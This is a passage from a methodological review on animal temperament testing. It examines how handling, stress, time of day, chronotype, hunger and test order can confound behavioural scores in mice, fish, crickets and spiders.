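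The effect of handling on exploration does not depend on this model and matters more for temperament research. Tail handling would make a whole group look less exploratory. It could also make individuals harder to tell apart, because many mice would score zero, like the cod that all stayed in the shelter.

In a second experiment with 32 mice, handled by tail or tunnel, half of each group first spent ten minutes in the empty arena. This acclimation increased exploration (p = 0.04), but less than tunnel handling did. Even after acclimation, the tail-handled mice showed little interest in the new scent.

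### A recent fright or a history of handling

When a mammal meets a threat, its nerves and adrenal glands release adrenaline within seconds. A slower chain of signals, from the hypothalamus through the pituitary gland to the adrenal glands, then raises corticosterone over several minutes. A mouse that starts a five- or ten-minute test right after being handled therefore probably spends much of it with its stress response still building. Meyer and colleagues tracked this response by taking blood before a 15-minute confinement in a tube, at the end of it, and after another 75 minutes of recovery.

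The hormone level does not show how long behaviour stays changed, and repeated handling can have an effect that one bad experience does not. Henderson and colleagues studied both issues in 48 BALB/c mice. After five days of tail or tunnel handling, they restrained some of the mice by the scruff for ten seconds a day on four days. Immediately after the last restraint, these mice spent less time with the handler's hand than unrestrained mice. But tunnel-handled mice still approached more than tail-handled mice, whether or not they had been restrained. The tunnel-handled mice also entered the open arms of the plus-maze more often the next day (p < 0.001).

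The mice then spent four to eight weeks in the main colony, where staff picked them up only once a week, by the same method as before. From the first day after their return, tail-handled mice avoided the hand more than tunnel-handled mice. The earlier restraint no longer had a detectable effect (p = 0.83). The effect of a few days of restraint therefore seems to have faded, while the difference between handling methods persisted with weekly lifts. The experiment does not show whether that difference would have lasted without them.

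Next, the researchers injected 20 of the mice with salt water three times and briefly anaesthetised the other 24 three times. The difference in how much tail-handled and tunnel-handled mice approached the hand was smaller right after these procedures than the next day. A researcher who tested mice only right after an injection could therefore underestimate the effect of handling. Injection also seems to have disturbed the hungry mice in the dopamine experiment.

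The effect of handling again depended on the measure. In a final plus-maze test, tail-handled mice made fewer entries into the open arms overall. Among the anaesthetised mice, those handled by tunnel also spent more time on the open arms, but among the injected mice, time there did not differ between handling methods (p = 0.59).

Handling history can also cause pseudo-repeatability, for example if one technician always lifts the mice in certain cages by the tail and another always moves the rest in a tunnel. Retesting after a day or a week would let a recent fright fade but would not remove this lasting difference.

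In most of these experiments, the mice also travelled to the test by their usual method, so their scores reflect both the latest lift and all the earlier ones. In *Effects of repetitive gentle handling of male C57BL/6NCrl mice on comparative behavioural*, Ueno, Takahashi and colleagues (2020) moved every mouse to its tests by the tail, so that only the mice's handling history differed. For three weeks, the experimenter had lifted ten of the 20 males by the tail once a day and let them rest in the hand for 30 seconds. These mice later spent more time on the open arms of the plus-maze (p = 0.006), but did not differ reliably from the others in the open field or the light-dark box. With ten mice per group, the study could have missed modest differences in those two tests.

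Ueno and colleagues suggest that the handled mice had become used to heights, since the hand was about 50 cm above the cage. They suspect that a transparent tunnel has the same effect, and they question whether tunnels reduce anxiety in general, but their experiment had no tunnel group to test this. Height also does not explain why tail-handled mice explored so little in the scent test, where the arena had walls and no drop, or why tail-handled mice entered the centre of an open field less often in Henderson and colleagues' work. But the objection is a fair warning about the plus-maze, where a change in the score need not mean a change in every kind of fear.

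### How far the effect extends

*Reducing Mouse Anxiety during Handling* (Gouveia and Hurst, 2013) reports that the effect of tail handling differed between strains, which makes it harder to correct for. Tail-handled mice of the outbred ICR strain made more wary stretches in the plus-maze than ICR mice lifted in a tunnel. Inbred C57BL/6 mice made about the same number either way (p = 0.78). Two laboratories that handle mice differently could therefore disagree about how much the strains differ in anxiety.

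The effect of handling may also depend on the animals' sex. *The impact of handling technique and handling frequency on laboratory mouse welfare* (Sensini, Inta and colleagues, 2020) compared tail and tunnel handling, daily or weekly, in 32 male and 32 female C57BL/6 mice. Tail-handled males floated motionless in a tank of water for longer than tunnel-handled males, which researchers often interpret as a sign of despair, but females showed no such difference. Females had more stress hormone products in their droppings when handled weekly than daily, with either method.

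Males handled daily by the tail also burrowed less than they had before, but a direct comparison of the handling groups showed no difference in burrowing. The study had only eight mice for each combination of sex, method and frequency, and did not include an open field or plus-maze. The results are a reason to test both sexes, but they do not show that handling affects the usual temperament scores only in males.

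Meyer and colleagues provide the strongest contrary evidence. They handled 112 mice of two strains, C57BL/6 and CD-1, once a week for ten weeks, which is closer to normal laboratory routine than daily sessions. In the open field, tunnel-handled C57BL/6 mice travelled further, but tail-handled ones spent more time in the centre (p = 0.028). In the light-dark box, tail-handled CD-1 mice spent more time in the light (p = 0.036). Researchers would usually interpret both the extra time in the centre and the extra time in the light as signs of lower anxiety in the tail-handled mice.

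Blood corticosterone did not differ between tunnel-handled and tail-handled mice before, during or after the stress test. After handling, tunnel-handled C57BL/6 mice had slightly more breakdown products of stress hormones in their droppings than tail-handled ones. Tail-handled C57BL/6 mice approached the hand less, but they also approached an unfamiliar baking scent less, so they may have been wary of new things in general. In CD-1 mice, handling did not significantly affect approach to the hand or the scent.

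The procedures differed, so these results don't overturn the earlier ones. Meyer and colleagues kept the tunnel outside the living area of the cage, and moving two mice took about 40 seconds by tunnel, compared with 10 seconds by the tail. Coaxing mice into the tube may have removed some of its advantage. The researchers also tested the mice in the light and chose a sample size that could reliably detect only fairly large effects. With so many measures, a few significant differences in either direction could be due to chance. But an effect that depends on this many details is a poor basis for correcting another laboratory's scores.

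A newer trial also found that handling affects approach more consistently than it affects anxiety scores. In *Generalizability of 3-day refined handling across mouse strains*, Marcotte, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared tail handling with three days of gentle handling, which involved cupping the mice, stroking them and letting them shelter between closed hands. They tested eight males and eight females per method in each of four strains. The table compares the gently handled mice with the tail-handled mice.

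| Strain | Time near the hand | Time in the centre of the open field | Time on the open arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| C57BL/6J | Longer | No clear difference | Longer, mainly in males |
| 129X1/SvJ | Longer, mainly in females | Longer | Longer |
| J:ARC(S), an outbred strain | Longer, mainly in males | Longer | No clear difference |
| BALB/cJ | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

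BALB/cJ mice did stay closer to the hand on average after gentle handling, so every strain improved on at least one measure of approach. But BALB/c mice, which reacted strongly to tail handling in the scent test, benefited least. Another test timed how soon hungry mice approached food in an unfamiliar box, and gentle handling had no overall effect in any strain.

Marcotte and colleagues assigned whole cages to a method. Each cage held four mice, so the eight mice of one sex on one method came from only two cages. Their main analysis still treated the mice as independent, so an effect that appears in one sex of one strain could partly reflect what happened in a single cage.

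None of these trials ran the same mice through the standard tests after both kinds of handling, so they do not show whether the boldest mouse after being lifted by the tail would also be the boldest after being carried in a tunnel.

### Who does the handling

The handler can also be a confound, especially if different people test different groups. To check this, Hurst and West had eight people each handle three cages of mice, using a different method for each cage. Two had never worked with rodents, while others cared for animals full-time. Neither who handled the mice nor how experienced they were detectably changed how the mice responded to the methods. This suggests that inexperience does not explain the effect of tail handling, although with only one cage per person and method, the comparison could have missed smaller differences.

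The effect of the handler's sex is less certain. Ueno and colleagues cite earlier work in which exposure to male experimenters stressed rodents, and Marcotte and colleagues cite evidence that handling by women reduced anxiety in male mice. A woman did all the preparatory handling in the 2026 trial, a man had done it in the group's previous study, and gentle handling helped in both. This suggests that gentle handling works whether a man or a woman does it. But the studies differed in other ways and neither compared male and female handlers directly, so they don't show whether mice respond to men and women in the same way.

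### Animals taken from familiar surroundings

Weeks of gentle handling are not possible for every animal. When shelter staff test a dog in its first days in a kennel, it has just lost its home and routine and is surrounded by strangers and barking dogs. If it growls at a person, the cause may be fear of the new surroundings, a lasting tendency to threaten people, or both. A single test cannot separate these explanations, yet the result may affect whether the shelter offers the dog for adoption.

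One way to check a test in captivity is to compare its scores with the same animals' behaviour where they normally live. Fisher, James and colleagues did this with wild field crickets in northern Spain (*Behaviour in captivity predicts some aspects of natural behaviour, but not others*, 2015). They placed 120 cameras at the crickets' burrows and repeatedly caught the same individuals for laboratory tests, usually every 10 to 20 days.

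In the laboratory, each cricket first spent at least 15 minutes in a small container. To measure shyness, the researchers then timed how long it took to leave a plastic tube. They also recorded its activity and exploration in a box. In the field, they measured shyness by frightening the cricket into its burrow and timing its return. Activity was the number of times it left the burrow area in a day, and exploration was the number of different burrows it visited.

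| Behaviour | Repeatability in the laboratory | Repeatability in the wild | Did the laboratory score predict behaviour in the wild? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 0.32 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Exploration | 0.29 | 0.12 | Probably, but the evidence was weaker |
| Shyness | 0.25 | 0.06 | No |

Fisher and colleagues suggest that the laboratory measure of shyness may reflect a reaction to the stress of an artificial situation. Another explanation is that shyness in the wild was barely repeatable, which left little for any laboratory score to predict. The expected correlation between one laboratory score and one field score is roughly

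correlation between the underlying traits × √(laboratory repeatability × wild repeatability)

Even if both tests measured exactly the same trait, the correlation for shyness would be only √(0.25 × 0.06), or about 0.12, and the correlation for activity would be about 0.26. Finding no relationship for shyness is therefore only weak evidence that the laboratory test measured stress instead.

The most cautious crickets are also missing from the comparison. In 41 per cent of laboratory trials, the cricket did not leave the tube within 30 minutes, and the researchers recorded no score. This was reasonable, because a cricket given the maximum time in every trial would have looked perfectly consistent. But the crickets that stayed inside may have been those most disturbed by capture.

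If the stress explanation is right, the laboratory repeatability of 0.25 does not show that the test is valid, because a cricket that reacts strongly to capture may do so every time.

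## Time of day: when the hour of testing changes which animal looks anxious

Mice are active at night, but researchers mostly work by day, so many temperament scores come from animals that would otherwise be asleep. In some experiments, changing the hour of testing shifts every animal's score by about the same amount, and in others it has no detectable effect. In at least one experiment, two strains of mouse differed in anxiety at one hour but not at another.

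### What differs between one hour and another

In mammals, a master clock in the hypothalamus controls daily rhythms throughout the body, as Nelson, Bumgarner and colleagues explain in *Time of day as a critical variable in biology* (2022). The clock depends on a feedback loop inside cells. Two proteins, CLOCK and BMAL, switch on the genes for two others, PER and CRY. As PER and CRY accumulate, they block CLOCK and BMAL, which stops their own production. Their levels then fall and the cycle begins again. Each cycle takes about 24 hours.

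An animal's internal clock keeps running without outside signals. In *Behavioral evidence for two-stage sleep in spiders*, spiders in constant near-darkness continued to alternate between active and inactive periods. Light normally keeps the clock in step with the day, but it also has direct effects, such as suppressing melatonin, a hormone that the body releases only in the dark. Many anxiety tests are unpleasant for a mouse because they use bright light, and the change in light is sharper for a mouse from a dark room than for one from a lit room.

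Other conditions change with the hour too. Testing a mouse in the middle of its rest period probably means waking it, and broken sleep can alter emotional reactions. Corticosterone follows a daily rhythm, so its level before a test depends on the hour even if nobody has disturbed the animal. The time since the animal's last meal also varies, which may explain the bolder behaviour Li and colleagues saw late in the light period.

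The hour of testing reflects several states of the animal at once, so a comparison between two hours shows only their combined effect. Readers also can't determine from clock time alone whether mice were tested during their day or their night, because many laboratories reverse the lighting so that the animals are active during working hours. Researchers who study daily rhythms instead use zeitgeber time, which for most purposes means hours since the lights came on. If the lights are on from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., 3 p.m. is zeitgeber time 8, in the mouse's rest period. If the lights are off from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., 3 p.m. is zeitgeber time 18, the middle of the mouse's night.

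### Two strains at three times of day

In *Heterogenising study samples across testing time improves reproducibility of behavioural data* (2019), Bodden, von Kortzfleisch and colleagues asked whether the hour of testing could change a comparison between two common inbred mouse strains, C57BL/6J and DBA/2N. They used 24 females of each strain, housed three to a cage. They randomly assigned one mouse from each cage to each of three half-hour testing windows, so differences between cages could not explain differences between hours. They also paired neighbouring cages of the two strains and tested the matching mice on the same day in the same window.

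The lights went off at 9 a.m., so the names of the windows describe the researchers' day and not the mice's.

| Window | Clock time | Time in the mice's cycle | Strain difference in anxiety-like behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 8:15–8:45 a.m. | Last hour of light | Present on some measures |
| Noon | 10:45–11:15 a.m. | About two hours into the dark | Present on some measures |
| Afternoon | 4:30–5:00 p.m. | Nearly eight hours into the dark | Not detected |

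Each mouse took five tests in the same order, at least a day apart and always in its own time window. The tests were the elevated plus-maze, the light-dark box, the open field, a free-exploration test and a small labyrinth that the mouse had to find its way through to get home.

The size of the strain difference depended on the testing window for six measures from the first three tests, including the share of time on the open arms of the plus-maze (p = 0.010) and the distance travelled in the centre of the open field (p = 0.044). The result was strongest for protected head dips, in which a mouse peers over the edge of an open arm while keeping its hind legs in the closed arm or on the central platform (p < 0.001). DBA/2N mice looked more anxious and explored less than C57BL/6J mice in the morning, at noon or both, depending on the measure, but the strains did not differ significantly in the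 afternoon. A laboratory testing before 9 a.m. and another testing after 4 p.m. could therefore follow the same written protocol and disagree about whether DBA/2N mice are the more anxious strain.

Testing nocturnal animals in the dark does not solve this problem. The noon and afternoon windows were both in the dark, yet strain differences that appeared at noon had gone by the afternoon. The mice's normal home-cage activity at that hour did not predict the result either. In the labyrinth, by contrast, differences between strains or between trials were significant only in the morning.

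In the free-exploration test, which is meant to measure trait anxiety, the difference between strains did not depend significantly on the hour of testing. Bodden and colleagues suggest that outside factors have less influence on a lasting trait. Their data fit that explanation, but the hour may also have had a smaller effect that the experiment could not detect. Each time window had only eight mice per strain, or seven in the afternoon DBA/2N group because one mouse had died, and the researchers had chosen a sample size that would reliably detect only large effects.

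The small groups also make the size of the other effects uncertain. The researchers analysed 20 measures without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the results with p-values just below 0.05 could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the head-dip result. Each mouse was tested in only one time window, so the experiment shows that the comparison between strains changed with the hour, but not whether the boldest mouse in the morning would still be the boldest in the afternoon.

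### Mixing the hours

Bodden and colleagues then used the same data to test whether spreading an experiment over two testing times would give more consistent results. They first treated the three windows as separate experiments, each with eight mice per strain. Then they made three mixed experiments of the same size by randomly drawing matched pairs of mice from two windows.

An invented example shows why mixing test times should help. Suppose the true difference between the strains is 10 points in the morning, 10 at noon and 0 in the afternoon. Three laboratories that each test in a different window will find differences of 10, 10 and 0. If each laboratory instead splits its mice equally between a different pair of windows, they will find 10, 5 and 5. The average is the same, but the results are closer together, and no laboratory concludes that the strains are identical.

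For each of the 20 measures, Bodden and colleagues calculated how much the strain difference varied between the three experiments relative to the variation among mice within them. This ratio was generally lower for the mixed experiments (p = 0.001), which they interpret as better reproducibility.

The principle is sound, but the simulation probably exaggerates the benefit. Mixing two windows adds variation within each experiment, which lowers the ratio even if the strain differences are no more consistent. The 20 measures also came from the same mice, and several overlap, so they are not 20 independent pieces of evidence. Bodden and colleagues say the approach still needs to be tested in other strains and between laboratories.

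Testing animals at a mix of hours works better for comparing groups than for comparing individuals. The effect of the hour largely cancels out when two strains are tested at the same mix of hours, but not when one mouse is tested in the morning and another in the afternoon.

### When the hour shifts every score, or none

The simplest case comes from *Characterization of Highper, an ENU-induced mouse mutant* (Eisener-Dorman, Bailey and colleagues, 2012), which studied mice descended from a male that moved far more than normal in the open field. The researchers put 57 mutants and 61 ordinary C57BL/6J mice in the arena for ten minutes, either between 8 a.m. and noon, with the lights on, or between 8 p.m. and midnight, in the dark phase.

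Both kinds of mouse travelled further in the dark phase, and the mutants travelled further than the ordinary mice in both phases. The researchers found no sign that the gap between them depended on the phase. The time of day therefore changed both groups' distances about equally, which does not bias the comparison as long as both are tested at the same time.

This does not contradict the strain experiment. The researchers had founded the mutant line from an extreme animal, and the difference in movement between the mutants and ordinary mice was very large. A moderate change with the hour could hardly have hidden it. The researchers also analysed movement rather than avoidance of exposed places. In the home cage, where nothing was unfamiliar, the mutants were no more active than ordinary mice by day or by night, so their high scores seem to reflect a reaction to the test rather than general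 restlessness.

Santos, Bever and colleagues (2019), in *Cancer and cancer survival modulates brain and behavior in a time-of-day-dependent manner*, found a larger effect of time of day. They compared mice with mammary tumours, mice whose tumours had been removed, and mice that had undergone surgery but never had a tumour. They tested 10 to 12 mice from each group in the light phase and a similar number in the dark phase. Over five minutes in the open field, mice moved much more and favoured the centre more in the dark phase (both p < 0.0001). This stronger preference for the centre was clear in the tumour-free mice and in those whose tumours had been removed, but not in the mice that still had tumours.

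The illness also had a significant effect on movement only in the dark phase, when mice that had lost their tumours moved less than the tumour-free controls. Mice with tumours tended to do the same. Santos and colleagues interpret this as fatigue that daytime testing would have missed. Mice move so little by day that there may be less room for an illness to slow them further. But a result that is significant at night and not by day does not prove that the effect differs between the two. When the researchers tested that difference directly, using movement in a Y-shaped maze, it fell just short of significance (p = 0.08).

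Mice do not always look bolder or livelier at night, although both of these studies could suggest that they do. In *Influence of diurnal phase on behavioral tests of sensorimotor performance*, Tsao, Flint and Huang (2022) found almost no such effect. They kept 12 C57BL/6 mice under normal lighting and 12 under reversed lighting, with six males and six females in each group. They tested the mice two hours after the lights came on or went off, first at eight weeks of age and again three months later.

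The groups did not differ in distance travelled or time spent in the centre of the open field, in either the first test or the retest. In the light-dark box, they were similar at first (p = 0.75), but on the retest the mice tested in the daytime, their rest period, spent more time in the light (p = 0.036), so this time they looked less anxious. They also travelled further in an elevated O-maze.

Tsao and colleagues could not tell whether this late difference came from the animals' age or from their memory of the first test. The first round had ended with two tests that used electric shocks, and the mice tested in their active period had learned to escape the shocks more successfully. Three months later, these mice also froze more when returned to the chamber where they had received shocks. If they remembered the first round better, they may have been more wary of the whole procedure, in which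 case the difference would partly reflect learning.

Lighting may explain some of the disagreement between the studies. Tsao and colleagues tested both groups in bright light, at 350 to 440 lux in the anxiety tests, whereas Bodden and colleagues used 25 to 40 lux. A mouse suddenly exposed to bright light during its active period may not behave as it normally would at night. Tsao and colleagues accept that dim red light might have given a different result. With 12 mice per group, they could also have missed a moderate effect in the open field, where the first comparison of time in the centre gave p = 0.09.

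### Early animals and late animals

Testing every animal at the same hour removes the problem only if all the animals follow the same daily rhythm. Many species have early and late individuals, as humans do, and biologists call this timing a chronotype. It depends partly on the length of the internal clock's cycle, which is often slightly shorter or longer than 24 hours. Individuals with shorter cycles generally become active earlier in the day, as *Female chronotype is not related to annual and lifetime reproductive success* explains.

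Suppose that an animal's expected boldness score rises and falls smoothly over the day:

score = daily average + swing × cos(360° × (hour of test − hour of peak) ÷ 24)

Suppose two animals' boldness scores both vary by 6 points either side of a daily average of 20, but one animal peaks at 10 p.m. and the other at 2 a.m. At 10 p.m., the early animal scores 26 and the late one 23. At 2 a.m., the scores are reversed, and at midnight they are equal. A researcher who always tests at 10 p.m. will find the early animal bolder every time, so keeping the hour constant creates pseudo-repeatability.

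Animals can also differ in how strong their rhythm is. A third animal with an average of 20 and no daily rhythm would score 6 points below the early animal at 10 p.m. and 6 points above it at 10 a.m. So the choice of hour can reverse two animals' order even if they don't have different peak hours.

The hour of testing can create a lasting false difference between animals only if individuals keep their own rhythms from day to day, and evidence from several species suggests that they do. In *Intrinsic individual variation in daily activity onset and plastic responses*, Meijdam, Müller and Eens (2022) recorded when female great tits became active on consecutive mornings in four breeding seasons. They attributed 27 per cent of the variation to the individual bird, as distinct from its nest box. *Female chronotype relates to lay date but not fitness* also reports repeatable timing in this species,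 within and across years. *Population-, sex- and individual level divergence in life-history and activity patterns* reports that individual killifish differ repeatably in how their activity changes over the day.

These rhythms may affect temperament scores. Martorell-Barceló, Signaroli and colleagues (2023) tested wild pearly razorfish in laboratory tanks on four consecutive days, then released them with acoustic tags (*Chronotypes-personality behavioural syndromes in wild marine fish*). This species sleeps buried in sand, which blocks the tag's signal, so the researchers could tell when each fish got up and went to rest.

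Martorell-Barceló and colleagues found that late-rising fish had been more aggressive towards a mirror in the laboratory. They found no link between rising time and exploration, activity or boldness, although they had both rising times and behaviour scores for only 22 to 29 fish, depending on the behaviour. They suggest that a late riser has to fight harder for territory because its neighbours are already up. If so, the difference in aggression is real. But the tests started between 8:30 a.m. and 12:30 p.m., so the difference may instead have arisen because late and early risers were at different points in their own daily cycles. Repeating the mirror test in the evening could have helped to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not do this. They recommend that future personality tests take account of daily changes in hormones.

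In *Biological clock function is linked to proactive and reactive personality types*, Tudorache, Slabbekoorn and colleagues (2018) put groups of ten zebrafish in a dark shelter, opened a hatch and ranked the fish by the order in which they came out. They compared gene activity in the brains of the first and last fish to emerge. Of the 100 genes that differed most, 20 were involved in the biological clock.

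The first fish to emerge had strong daily rhythms in clock genes, melatonin, the stress hormone cortisol and swimming. The last had almost none, and their cortisol stayed high throughout. When the researchers left the lights on for three days, the early fish gradually lost their swimming rhythm and came to resemble the late ones. The bold, early fish therefore seem to have needed the cycle of light and dark to keep their rhythm.

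Testing at a single hour could create a false ranking in this situation, so Tudorache and colleagues checked for it. They tested fish individually on two consecutive days, at 1, 7 or 13 hours after the lights came on, using all nine combinations of first-day and second-day times. Emergence times on the two days were positively correlated in every combination (0.38 to 0.91). The researchers conclude that emergence does not depend on the time of day.

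The result makes it unlikely that the ranking was only an effect of the hour. But with a correlation of 0.38, many fish could still have changed rank. The lights were on for 14 hours a day, so all three tests took place in the light, and the experiment cannot show whether the same fish would emerge first at night.

### Spiders tested around the clock

Only one of these studies measured the same individuals' boldness through both day and night. Watts, Ross and Jones (2015), in *Diel and life-history characteristics of personality*, tested female comb-footed spiders every four hours for four or five days. They blew a puff of air at each spider to imitate an approaching predator. A spider that raised its front legs in threat scored 1, one that played dead scored −1, and one that did neither after three puffs scored 0.

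Spiders without eggs mostly played dead during the day and became bold shortly before dark. Individuals still differed from one another after the researchers allowed for the hour, with a repeatability of about 0.3. But their order was only loosely consistent across trials, at 0.20 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order in every trial). The researchers estimated that the hour explained about as much of the variation as consistent differences between individuals did.

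Some of the reshuffling came from the test rather than the hour, because a score with only three values produces many ties and a puff of air is hard to repeat exactly. A comparison between two groups of females gives clearer evidence of the hour's effect. Females that had been guarding eggs were bolder on average than those without eggs, and their boldness changed less over the day (p = 0.046 for the difference in daily pattern). So the gap between the groups depended on the hour, much like the gap between the two mouse strains.

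The effect of testing hour also depends on what is measured. Watts, Herrig and colleagues studied a related species in *Diel Patterns of Foraging Aggression and Antipredator Behaviour* and found that both the hour and the individual predicted whether a spider would respond to prey. Only the individual predicted how quickly it attacked, and attack speed was only weakly repeatable, at 0.10.

### How often papers report the hour

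Readers can account for the time of testing only if a paper reports it. Nelson and colleagues checked 1,000 highly cited papers from 2015 and 2019, covering ten fields of biology. Only 6.1 per cent gave enough timing information for others to repeat the work at the same point in the daily cycle. This figure overstates the problem for temperament research, since some of the papers described protein structures or cells in a dish.

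Their figures for behavioural science are more relevant. Of 100 papers in that field, 55 used standard laboratory tests of learning, emotion, attention or movement, and 19 of those gave the time for every test. All 19 used nocturnal rats or mice, but 14 tested them in the light phase. *A wake-up call*, a review of research on fast-acting antidepressants, found a similar gap in 91 highly cited animal studies with behavioural tests. Of these, 35 disclosed when in the daily cycle they ran the tests, and only seven of those 35 tested the animals solely in their active period.

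Researchers may choose the time of testing carefully and test every animal at the same hour, but leave the hour out of the paper. Without the hour and the lighting schedule, a reader who finds two studies in conflict can't check whether timing explains it. Nelson's own group once reported normal balance in mice lacking an enzyme common in the cerebellum, a brain region that coordinates movement. They had tested the mice between 2 and 4 p.m., with the lights on. When they later tested such mice in the dark phase, they found striking differences in balance and coordination.

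## Designing tests that keep state and trait apart

If a paper reports the hour of testing, the animals' last meal and the handling method, readers can spot a possible confound, but they usually can't remove it. Researchers have to control for it when they design the test. They can hold a state constant, let it vary and average over it, or create it deliberately to measure its effect on scores. None of these designs deals with every way a state can distort a score.

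### Putting every animal in the same state

The simplest design is to put all the animals in the same state. In *Personality, sperm traits and a test for their combined dependence*, researchers kept 56 male guppies on a high or low ration for a month and timed how soon each fish left a refuge, usually in two tests two days apart. To limit the effects of hunger, they fed every fish 4 per cent of its body weight on the day of a test. This was the usual daily ration for the high-diet fish but twice the usual for the low-diet fish, so the two groups may not have been equally full.

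Boldness had a repeatability of 0.46 in the high-diet fish and 0.10 in the low-diet fish. This could mean that a month on the low diet still affected the scores after a full meal. But the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from −0.26 to 0.99, so the experiment cannot show whether the meal removed this effect.

Researchers can also test animals at the same time of day. Šlipogor, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and social environment predict cognitive performance in common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus)*, gave 27 of these small monkeys five personality tests, then repeated them after a two-week break. They ran every test between 9 a.m. and noon, with the animals in random order and three days between tests. Testing only in the morning removes differences between morning and afternoon, but not between early and late risers. The random order also matters, because a monkey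 that always went first could score consistently differently from one that always went last.

Hunger is harder to hold constant than time of day, because animals use up their reserves at different rates and so are not equally hungry after the same number of hours without food. *The role of nutritional state* describes an experiment in which young sea bass went without food for seven days. Fish with higher metabolic rates lost weight faster and were more active after the fast, although metabolic rate and activity had been unrelated before it. *Does individual variation in metabolic phenotype predict fish behaviour and performance?* describes a similar result in sticklebacks. The fish that lost the most weight without food also sped up the most in coming out of cover after a fright.

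A standard fast can therefore make the animals that burn energy fastest look the boldest. If they burn it fastest every time, repeating the same fast will produce the same ranking and make the scores look reliable.

Researchers can instead match animals on a sign of the state itself. Kamath and colleagues, for example, restricted food until their mice reached a target body weight. But a measurable sign of a state may be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Varga and colleagues found that an anxiety test quickly raised corticosterone in rats, but neither the resting nor the raised level correlated with the rats' anxiety scores. They could not have used the hormone to work out how much stress had changed each rat's score.

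Even if researchers made every animal equally hungry, the scores might hold only at that level of hunger, because hunger can change how animals rank, as it did with the two mice in the earlier example. Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *Context dependency of trait repeatability and its relevance for management and conservation*, a review of fish research, reports that individual differences in risk-taking among sea bass persisted through a week without food. Cod also kept their rank order in sprint speed after being starved and fed again, but a period of feeding made sprint speed less repeatable in sea bass.

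Links between traits can depend on the chosen state too. In the guppy experiment, bolder males had faster sperm on the low ration but not on the high one. The difference between the correlations fell just short of significance, so it may be due to chance. Still, a researcher who tested only one group would have no reason to suspect that the link might depend on diet.

### Letting animals settle

Much of an animal's stress during a test comes from the test itself, and this stress may fade as repetition makes the procedure familiar. In *Repeatability analysis improves the reliability of behavioral data*, Rudeck, Vogl and colleagues (2020) put 68 male mice from three strains in a small open field once a day for seven days. A handler first gripped each mouse by the neck to imitate the stress of an injection. The mouse then spent five minutes in the arena, and the researchers analysed only the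 last three.

The researchers also controlled other states. The same woman handled all the mice, in random order each day. She tested them between 9 and 11 a.m. in winter and between 10 a.m. and noon in summer, when the lights came on an hour later, so the mice were always four to six hours into their rest period.

On average, the mice travelled about half as far on the second day as on the first. The repeatability of distance, calculated over three days at a time, was only 0.03 for days 1 to 3 but between 0.50 and 0.62 in every later three-day period. The researchers conclude that three days of settling were enough for these mice.

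Part of this jump comes from how repeatability was calculated. The mice tended to travel less after the first day, and the analysis counted this shared fall as variation within individuals. Repeatability over days 1 to 3 would therefore have been low even if the mice had kept the same ranking. Still, the later values show that, once the mice had settled, about half of the remaining variation came from stable differences between them.

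However, a settled mouse is no longer exploring an unfamiliar place. Rudeck and colleagues recommend the method for questions that need a familiar setting, such as how active an animal normally is. It would be a poor way to measure boldness, because a boldness test needs an unfamiliar setting. Testing on consecutive days also does not separate temperament from a state that lasts all week, such as an infection.

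### Balancing the hour and the order of tests

Researchers can also vary the hour of testing on purpose. Mixing testing times within each group makes comparisons between groups fairer, but a fair comparison of individuals requires testing every animal at every chosen hour.

If boldness follows a smooth daily wave, averaging two tests taken twelve hours apart removes the effect of time of day. The early and late animals in the daily rhythm example had the same daily average of 20 but scored 26 and 23 at 10 p.m. At 10 a.m. they would score 14 and 17, so both would average 20 and the false difference between them would disappear. In practice, averaging would not remove the effect completely, because real rhythms are less regular and a test in the rest period also wakes the animal.

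The order of the tests also matters, because one test can change an animal's state in the next. In *The relationship between anxiety and depression in animal models* (1999), mice took the plus-maze and a forced swim a week apart, in one order or the other. Those that swam first looked more anxious in the maze. Waiting a few days between tests may therefore not be enough.

Many studies give every animal the same tests in the same order. In *The Unexpected Effects of Beneficial and Adverse Social Experiences during Adolescence*, each mouse took the plus-maze, a dark-light test, the open field and then free exploration, at the same intervals and in the first five hours of light. All the mice therefore had the same testing history, which makes comparisons between them fairer. But free exploration always came last, so if the mice had behaved differently in it than in the other tests, the cause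 could have been the test itself or the three before it.

Varga and colleagues divided their rats among six orders of the plus-maze, open field and light-dark box. Averaged over all the rats, the effects of order should largely cancel out, which protects comparisons between tests or groups. But each rat experienced only one order, so its individual score still includes the effect of that order.

### Creating the state on purpose

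Researchers can measure how much a state changes temperament scores by inducing that state and testing the same animals with and without it. In *Routine metabolic rate is not associated with boldness in zebrafish*, researchers skipped the morning feed so that 91 zebrafish fasted for 16 hours, and compared each fish's behaviour with and without the fast. The fast lowered metabolic rate in both strains tested, so the treatment had worked. But it did not detectably change how far the fish stayed from the bottom of the tank, in either sex of either strain.

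The researchers conclude that fasting did not affect boldness. Most of their measures support this, although fasted fish of one strain differed in how far they kept from the centre (p = 0.022 in females and 0.011 in males). With so many comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. Sixteen hours may be a mild fast for a fish, so the result suggests that a missed meal is not a major concern in zebrafish tests, but it is little evidence about longer shortages.

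When each animal is tested once in a given state and once out of it, half should experience the state in their first test and half in their second. Otherwise the effect of the state gets mixed up with the effect of having taken the test before. Schrader, Taylor and colleagues did this with lighting in *Repeated elevated plus maze trials* (2018). Six rats took the plus-maze in dim light and then in bright light, and seven took it in the reverse order. Lighting changed how far the rats travelled on the open arms (p = 0.003) but not how much they moved overall (p = 0.64).

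Testing each animal once in each state is enough to estimate the average effect of the state, but not to tell which animals react most. In the invented population with a trait variance of 4, a state variance of 3 and an error variance of 3, the error in the difference between two scores has a variance of 3 + 3 = 6, or a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If hunger raised every mouse's score by 4 points, many mice would still appear to shift by less than 2 or more than 6 because of this error. To show that mice differ in their response to hunger, a researcher has to test each one several times while hungry and several times while fed.

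### State anxiety, trait anxiety and the choice of test

Rodent researchers took the distinction between state and trait anxiety from human psychology. Psychologists can ask people how anxious they feel now and how anxious they generally feel. Mice can't answer, so researchers looked for a different test to stand in for each question. Clément and colleagues follow a convention from Belzung and Griebel, using the plus-maze and light-dark box for state anxiety and free exploration for trait anxiety.

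Free exploration tests are designed to provoke as little passing fear as possible. The animal starts in a place it knows and can go back there at any time. If this works, the score should depend less on momentary stress and be more repeatable.

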